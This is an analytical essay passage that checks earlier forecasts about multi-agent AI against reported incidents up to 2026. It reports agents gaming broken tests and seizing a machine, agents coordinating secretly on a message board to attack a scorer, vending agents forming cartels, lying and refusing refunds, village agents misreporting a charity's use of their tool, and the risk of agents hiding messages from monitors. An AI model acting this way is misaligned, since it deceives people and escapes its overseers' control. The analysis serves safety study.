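Manheim correctly predicted that opponents would mislead agents and take over their goals, but the methods were mostly different from those he and the researchers he cited had concentrated on, which were poisoned training data, altered rewards and control of the victim's computer. In the attacks on LLM agents described here, attackers wrote messages in plain language and did not alter a model's training or reward. The impostor who took over an agent's files only had to ask. Manheim had suggested that breaking into the computer might be much easier than fooling the agent, but for these agents, fooling them was easier.

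Anthropic's lying scout is the closest match to input spoofing, although its lies misled a model after it had been trained rather than corrupting what it learned. Input filtering has not yet been tested, because no opponent in these experiments deliberately hid true evidence.

Gleave and colleagues' result held up in Go, a much harder game, against superhuman players and through the same mechanism. They hoped that repeated training would protect the victim, but in Go it has not done so thus far. The opponents trained to exploit LLM agents have mostly been pieces of text, and a short warning has been enough to stop the ones tested.

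In 2019 it was easy to predict that people would try to deceive AI agents, since fraudsters had been deceiving people by email for decades. But none of the listed works from 2015 to 2020 describes prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in the material it was supposed to examine.

There is also little evidence of agents attacking other agents. In most of these cases, a person or a researcher's script started the trouble. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, also involved people using agents rather than agents attacking each other.

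Ordinary software that checked the account's permanent ID would have stopped the impostor who copied an owner's display name, provided the agent could not waive the check. Clean training data and a well-protected reward would not have prevented the impersonation.

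## What training agents together does to them

An attacker who plants text where an agent will read it relies on habits the agent learned in training. Training also shapes how the agent treats other agents. Experiments from 2017 to 2019 led to predictions that agents trained against each other would keep driving one another to new strategies, and that agents trained to communicate with each other would drift into codes people could not read.

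### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, some walls and movable boxes, and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 percent of the game while the hiders prepared. After that, the hiders gained a point for every moment when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost a point for every moment when any of them was visible. The seekers' score was the reverse.

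The reward did not mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the area, far from the shelter |
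| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, but the seekers got around this by using a flaw in the simulation. An agent could push itself along without touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. Agents also exploited small errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders left the playing area, shielded by boxes.

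### Rivals as teachers

Earlier that year, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) had given a general argument for expecting this kind of escalation. Suppose one player puts black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into the game of Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. Each improvement by one player gives the other a new problem to solve, so competition generates its own series of lessons, which Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum.

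Leibo and colleagues did not claim that the lessons must keep getting harder. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches to paper teaches the opponent to choose scissors, which makes rock a good choice again. Both players keep changing strategy and neither improves. Learning programs can get stuck in a similar cycle if they forget how to beat old strategies, so developers usually make them practise against both the latest version and many earlier ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because culture gave them an exceptionally long memory.

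The hide-and-seek agents did not cycle through the same strategies, but they probably ran out of new ones to discover. Baker and colleagues doubted that the game in its existing form would produce a seventh stage, and the agents reached fewer stages when the games varied less. The agents' skills also carried over poorly to five related tests, such as remembering where boxes had gone. Agents that had first played hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on only three of the tests, and not by much. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can push each other towards strategies their designers did not expect, but much weaker evidence that this continues indefinitely.

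### Bots that haggled over hats

The best-known warning about language came from Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two bots exchanged messages to divide up a few books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each bot, but the bots valued the individual items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

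Lewis and colleagues first trained their bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The bots then practised by reinforcement learning, with the final deal as the reward. When both bots learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers trained only one and kept the other fixed. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they also gave the learning bot one update on the human conversations.

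The paper describes a routine change to a training method, although several newspapers that summer reported that Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented a secret language. The reward depended on the deal, not the wording, so when both bots were learning, nothing kept them speaking proper English to each other.

With these precautions, the drift was small. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a human-written message. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, and part of the increase may reflect a change in what the bot tended to say rather than worse English.

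The bots also learned to deceive, although nobody had programmed them to. A bot would pretend to want an item that was worthless to it, then give it up as if making a concession. The toughest bot, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message, outscored its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2 on average. But it reached a deal in only 57 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent for a bot that only imitated people, which averaged slightly more points, 4.7. The toughest bot had practised against a partner that gave in to repeated demands, whereas people often walked away.

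### When a private code works well enough

Unlike Lewis and colleagues' bots, which started with English, the bots in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) started with meaningless symbols. One bot saw an object, such as a red, filled square. The other had to find out two of the object's three attributes (colour, shape and style) by asking two questions. Each question and each answer was a single symbol. Each attribute had four possible values, so there were 64 objects.

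The bots always learned to solve the task for the objects they had trained on. The test of their language was whether it also worked for new objects:

| Different question symbols | Different answer symbols | Answering bot remembers earlier exchange | Both attributes correct for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own two-symbol codes. It didn't need a system for assigning codes because there were 4,096 possible pairs for only 64 objects. But without a system, the codes couldn't be used to describe a new object.

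Even with twelve answer symbols, enough for one per colour, shape and style, the bots invented another irregular code, in which the second answer could not be understood without the first. They developed a regular language only when the answering bot had four symbols and no memory. It could not tell which round it was in, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. When the other bot asked about colour, for example, each of the four symbols stood for one colour.

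A shared reward teaches agents to understand each other, but it does not teach them to communicate in a way anyone else can understand. Kottur and colleagues got a readable language by restricting the agents so that they could not develop an unreadable one.

### Why language models avoided both at first

LLM agents start out with a language that developers and other agents already understand. A private code would have to work noticeably better than English before training favoured it. Lewis and colleagues had kept their bots readable by mixing human conversations into the training, and training LLMs on an enormous amount of human text has a similar effect. The early LLM agents also trained mostly alone, so they had no rivals to adapt to or partners to share a code with.

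Agents can still learn to exploit a flawed environment even when they have no rival. OpenAI found many examples of this when it reviewed the training behind the July 2026 attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it reached the original through a flaw in the test and copied it. Another had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed it. The agents earned a reward for this kind of behaviour, and in one training run they probed their environment more and more often.

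This is very similar to riding a box across the playing area. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' defence had made the seekers' ordinary methods useless. OpenAI's agents had no opponent, but they had tasks that were broken or impossible to solve as intended.

### Training to work with subagents

OpenAI now trains its most capable models with a collaboration tool that lets them start and direct a few subagents. It believes this training led to the agents' unwanted cooperation in July 2026.

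In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels. These often began when an agent found a note that another agent had left in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test how the system worked. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Some of this multi-agent training was accidental. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could reach an unauthorised message board.

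Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes subagent training made the agents defer to one another. This is plausible because a subagent's job is to carry out another agent's instructions, and a model might learn to follow any confident request from an agent. One agent on the message board reasoned, "We should obey collective," even though it expected an experiment to ruin its own run.

Deference explains only part of what happened, however. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 attackers. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, while far more wanted information about the scorer. This makes it hard to accept the stronger claim in Leech and Fraser's *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026) that the agents apparently gave the message board as much authority as a developer's instructions. Most attackers seem to have joined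 because the group's project suited their own task.

OpenAI's evidence about the cause comes from looking back through the reasoning its agents produced in training. That evidence can show that a behaviour grew, but it cannot easily separate the effect of the collaboration tool from the effects of impossible tasks and shared storage. A better test would train the same model with and without the tool.

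If the tool is mainly responsible, developers can try to prevent unauthorized coordination by changing how they train subagents. Anderson would be more worried if the agents had learned from reinforcement learning in general that recruiting others is a good way to succeed, because they might then learn this from any sufficiently hard task. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed.

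### Cartels in the vending business

The clearest evidence about competitive training comes from the simulated vending contest, Vending-Bench Arena. According to Anderson, Claude models in the contest began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds after Anthropic introduced training to help them resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed the behaviour on this training combined with training on business tasks. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

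This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's because Anthropic changed the training and the behaviour changed too. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, so the result does not show which was responsible. Successive models may also differ in other ways.

The behaviour doesn't look much like self-defence. Refusing a refund harms a customer, and forming a cartel requires cooperating with the rivals the model was supposed to resist. The models may have learned a general idea of how a ruthless business behaves. Even without the training, agents running on Opus 4.8 sabotaged each other in an Anthropic experiment that gave them conflicting instructions for one codebase.

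Developers rarely test for such problems. Anderson knows of no multi-agent tests in the reports they publish with new models except Vending-Bench Arena and, in the report for Anthropic's Opus 5, some basic tests of what groups of agents can do.

None of this shows LLM agents pushing one another to keep finding new strategies, which requires rivals that keep learning from each other. Anderson, apparently not counting practice against hostile agents, writes that subagent training is the only multi-agent training laboratories have made public. But Anderson expects developers to do more multi-agent training, and to make it more complex, as they prepare agents for larger tasks.

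The closest thing to an autocurriculum among LLM agents so far came from cooperation, without further training. As OpenAI's message board filled up, agents had trouble finding replies. One created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and within roughly eight more hours other agents were copying it. One of the later mailboxes grew to 124 entries. A later group of agents that found the board also adopted the practice of signing messages. The board preserved solutions after the agents that had found them stopped running, the role Leibo and colleagues assign to human culture.

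### Messages in compressed English

In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas: "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The "zz" put the message at the top of the listing, which ran in reverse alphabetical order. "PHASEONE" comes from the name of the program the agent had to attack, and "ARV010841" identifies the weakness it had to use. "NO_CONSUMER" means that nothing in the program uses the output of the faulty part, so the weakness can't reveal the flag.

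The shared system explains much of this style. Agents wrote their messages as folder names, which had a length limit, so they left out small words and joined the rest with underscores. But they also left out words in their private reasoning, where the limit didn't apply. One wrote, "We need set decision threshold." So training may also have encouraged brevity.

People could read the agents' messages but sometimes misunderstood them. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that agents were using it as a name. They were also unsure what parts of some agents' reasoning meant. Leech and Fraser describe the language as "English or something close to English" and say that the group had its own dialect. The investigators identified 5,855 files that agents had exchanged and reassembled 4,489 of them. Most of the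 reassembled files were standard compressed archives, but 28 were in a standard encrypted format.

Research in 2017 had shown how agents' messages could become unreadable, but readable messages did not protect OpenAI either. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board. The response staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI let the agents continue.

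### Will the messages stay readable?

Anderson argues that training may make messages harder to read. Subagents often work under limits on words and turns, which gives them a reason to shorten their messages. Kottur and colleagues' bots developed more regular language when they had fewer different symbols to use, but a word limit may not have the same effect. It leaves an LLM with its whole vocabulary, so the LLM could still invent a separate abbreviation for everything it often needs to mention, much as the bots with 64 symbols did.

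Competition could add to the problem. If developers reward each agent for its own contribution to a shared project, agents may learn to disguise their work so that others can't take credit for it. Anderson also warns that penalising agents whenever a monitor catches them could teach them to hide messages from the monitor.

These are arguments rather than measurements. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which removes one source of pressure. In the 2026 incident, agents that planned to deceive the scorer usually stated the plan plainly in their reasoning.

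### Verdict

The prediction that agents trained against each other would develop escalating strategies has not yet been tested on LLM agents. LLM agents exploit flawed environments as the hide-and-seek agents did, but they have done so when given impossible tasks, even without competition. In Vending-Bench Arena, competitive training probably made Claude models behave worse in one simulated business, but it did not produce a series of moves and countermoves. The prediction seems premature rather than irrelevant, since escalation was absent mainly because laboratories did not train their agents that way.

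The prediction that agents would develop unreadable codes has failed so far. OpenAI trained models to communicate with each other, and investigators who examined tens of thousands of the messages found terse English. The 2017 results were sound, but they applied to bots that either started without human language or were not constrained to keep using it. Training on human text will continue to favour readable messages, so a shorthand that takes longer and longer to decipher is more likely than a wholly private language.

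Neither prediction covered what happened in OpenAI's case, where training made agents cooperate when nobody wanted them to. Developers who want readable messages can still use Lewis and colleagues' precautions, which are to let agents practise with a fixed partner and to train them regularly on human conversations. Those precautions would not have stopped the agents on the message board from organising an attack, because those agents already wrote in clear English.

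## Teams of agents that fail at their assigned work

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well on something they were not allowed to do. Many other teams of LLM agents have done their assigned work badly, even though their members shared a goal and no outsider interfered.

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers paid little attention to teams of agents that fail at their assigned work. In Manheim's toy models, each agent is good at optimising its metric, and failures come from the metric or from other agents. None of those agents loses its notes or reports an unfinished job as done.

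### Drexler's division of labour

Drexler described most fully how AI systems would divide work. He pictured a collection of services in which narrow ones, such as language translation, would combine into broader ones, and some would only coordinate others. Separate systems would develop and upgrade all the services, so a translation service would not need to be able to improve itself. With enough services, people could have AI that does almost anything without building a general-purpose agent. Drexler wrote in a chapter heading that such agents "offer no compelling value".

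Companies now divide work much as he described. Magentic-One, a system from 2024, has an orchestrator that directs separate agents for the web, files, coding and the command line. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that such designs were in commercial use by 2025. The teams have since grown. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites two versions of the Chinese model Kimi, one that can split a task among up to 100 subagents and another that can use up to 300.

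The workers in these teams are often copies of one general model with different instructions and tools, whereas Drexler had expected each worker to be good at something different. The model that writes code can also translate a letter, and companies evidently value that range. They use several agents mainly to save time, or because one agent cannot keep track of everything at once.

His kind of specialist may still be the best reason to have a team. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in permissions, underlying models or expertise. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which a single agent matched or beat several kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of tokens to reason with.

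### Fourteen types of failure

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. Six experts developed a list of fourteen failure types from 150 of the runs. Their agreement on the labels was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM then labelled the full set.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
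|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; reasoning one way and acting another |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

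"Misalignment" here means poor coordination between agents, not bad goals. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often a team fails.

An agent working alone can also fail in several of these ways, such as by repeating a step, forgetting what it was told or stopping too early. These count as multi-agent failures only if working in a team makes them more likely. Cemri and colleagues' data cannot show whether it does, because every run involved a team.

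Changing the agents' roles or the structure of the team improved results by up to 15.6 percent, so poor design was part of the problem. But *ToMAS* (2026) notes that detailed role descriptions mostly reduce design failures, while agents still misread what their teammates know and intend.

The list also depends on how the teams worked. Cemri and colleagues' agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have different owners and keep their data private. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but they fail in new ways. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if the request happens to use the right words.

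### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams used both an orchestrator and debate. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 combinations of model, task set and agent setup.

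| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with the worst kind of team | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 percent gain in financial analysis is a rise in success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent.

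Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent read news about regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting in Minecraft can't be divided this way. A single agent makes a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. The team used its limited budget on messages about the task.

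Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. Software repair and Minecraft fit the rule. Office tasks don't, since debating agents did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded well under 45 percent of the time, yet using a team improved results by almost nothing. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

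### How small errors add up

If ten agents work in a chain and each has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that ruins the result, the chain fails about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^10). A checker that catches and corrects four out of five mistakes after each step would reduce the error rate per step to 1 percent and the chain's failure rate to about 10 percent.

Real checkers may be much weaker. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average. The same reduction would lower this example's error rate from 5 to about 3.9 percent, and the chain would still fail a third of the time.

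The same arithmetic applies to one agent that does all ten steps itself. A team adds the risk that an agent will pass on a conclusion without the doubts that went with it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability from very little evidence. The later agents had not checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In another case, criticising each other's forecasts made the agents' answer worse, because the group abandoned a minority view that was correct.

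Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination problems caused, based on the records of the runs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both alongside a theorem about how often teams fail, but they cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53 percent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks, or 1.2 times as many as a single agent, and centralised teams failed 54 percent.

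### What newer models do better

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a team's results depended heavily on the model. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which become part of the program only when somebody merges them.

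In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both left most of them unmerged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while often editing files that others had written.

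Anthropic says that the agents that kept to their own files hardly worked together. That may be too harsh, since engineers commonly avoid conflicts by giving each part of a program a clear owner. The quality of the finished game is a better test, and no team made a good one. Every game had a baffling interface and was very hard to learn. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

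Teams did better when their members did not depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum to coordinate. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched assigned locations on their own found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas that the separate agents had searched. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so it was worth using both methods. Some team members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which is closer to what Drexler described than a team of copies with assigned roles is.

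Another of Anthropic's tests required four agents to pool what they knew to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed which option was right. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not share or use what their members knew.

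Anthropic argues that this problem is the opposite of trusting a liar, and that making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem but worsen the other. But Mythos 5 also did best in the test with the lying scout, so it seems to be better at judging when to trust a source, not simply more trusting.

### Life in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative, runs a much less controlled project called the AI Village. Agents from several companies share a group chat and spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as raising money for charity. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. Christine Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer.

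In Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, many of the problems begin with memory. After 40 actions, an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. The agent may record in the summary that an issue is resolved but leave out how uncertain it was, and other agents then rely on that summary. Agents also write guides and lists of lessons for each other, but rarely read them.

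In one case, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and later falsely told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million people.

The agents sometimes trusted their shared story more than a person who corrected them. They spent a day looking for a document, and when humans told them it did not exist, they took this as an attempt to make them doubt reality. A confident agent could also make others doubt something true. During a game, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the logs, but some of the group still began to doubt the evidence.

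Agents also had trouble telling when they had done enough. When they were asked how they might use a tool for hiring humans, within five minutes they had expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a data dashboard. In other cases they stopped early, sometimes because another agent had announced that it was finishing for the day.

These incidents show that teams of different models can fail in these ways too, not just teams of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. Because the incidents were selected, they cannot show how common such failures are or which models are most prone to them.

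### Were these failures unforeseen?

Software engineers would recognise many of these failures. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) opens with a line from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The paper then tests whether theories about networks of computers also apply to LLM agents.

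One of these is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when several workers share it:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the fraction of the job that workers can do at the same time, and s is the number of workers. Five agents can do a job up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of it can be done in parallel, but at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20 percent can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents 20 coding tasks each. As the law predicts, teams gained most when the tasks were largely independent, though they usually fell short of the limit. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents divided the work themselves. Agents in the teams that divided their own work edited the same file at the same moment, replaced a teammate's finished work, and started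 on functions before the code those functions needed was ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks.

One advantage of self-organised teams was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. Computer scientists also knew about this trade-off, and they have standard remedies for conflicts, such as a lock, which lets a worker claim a task so that others leave it alone. *Avalon-M1* describes a project in which 16 agents used a task list with locks. This worked until all the agents got stuck on the same bug, after which having more agents no longer helped.

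Psychologists have known since the 1980s that human groups also fail to pool evidence, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic acknowledges the similarity to teams of agents. Cemri and colleagues drew on organisation theory, which studies how groups of capable people fail.

Manheim's paper cites work on economics, game theory and machine learning, but none on distributed software or teamwork. That was a reasonable choice in a short paper, since he had set basic design failures aside. People who worried about very powerful AI also had little reason to study teams of agents that could not finish a simple game.

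But some of these failures matter for safety. Drexler's protection against deceptive AI relies on other systems to find faults in a proposal, and almost a quarter of the failures Cemri and colleagues counted were failures of checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so somebody also has to check the system as a whole.

### Which failures will last

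Leaving work unmerged already looks like a temporary problem, since newer Claude models have largely stopped doing it. Some communication failures also look temporary. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers, alone and in pairs, and found that they performed worse in pairs. A simple change to the prompt eliminated failures such as not requesting information from a partner, not using the partner's reply, and re-deriving information the partner already had. Since changing the prompt was enough, the models must already have had the necessary abilities.

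The failure to pool evidence may also be temporary, but only one of the models in Anthropic's test had mostly overcome it. Anthropic does not expect these problems to go away on their own as models become more intelligent. Its results are more encouraging than that, but they come from one company's models and do not show whether greater intelligence or training for teamwork caused the improvement.

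Memory will probably improve as models become able to process more text at once. Kozobarich expects this to help, but points out that agents must still decide what a later agent will need to know. Failures on open-ended goals are harder to fix. A program can be called finished when it passes its tests, but a campaign against poverty has no such test, so even with a better model, somebody must define what would count as enough.

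Better agents will not remove the limits on dividing work, because they cannot do two steps at once if the second depends on the first. The number of pairs of agents that might need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 10 among five agents to 3,160 among 80. An orchestrator avoids most of those conversations but can become a bottleneck. People may use fewer teams for work that doesn't divide well, especially as single agents get better at it.

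### Verdict

Drexler correctly forecast that coordinated AI services would divide up complex work, but general models do most of the jobs he expected specialists to do. His claim that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value has so far been wrong. That claim was riskier than his forecast about dividing up work, since engineers were already building large programs out of smaller services in 2019.

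The works from 2015 to 2020 did not predict most of the team failures. Overwritten files are an exception because they are a kind of coordination failure, though Manheim modelled a different kind, wasteful bidding. Dafoe and colleagues also deserve some credit for treating communication and understanding other agents as abilities that developers would have to build. Hammond and colleagues later forecast that clashes between agents with a shared goal would tend to fade as AI improved, which fits the newer Claude models well.

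Better goals or metrics would not have helped most of these teams. The self-organised coding agents already had the right goal, but they needed someone to decide in advance which agent would write each file.
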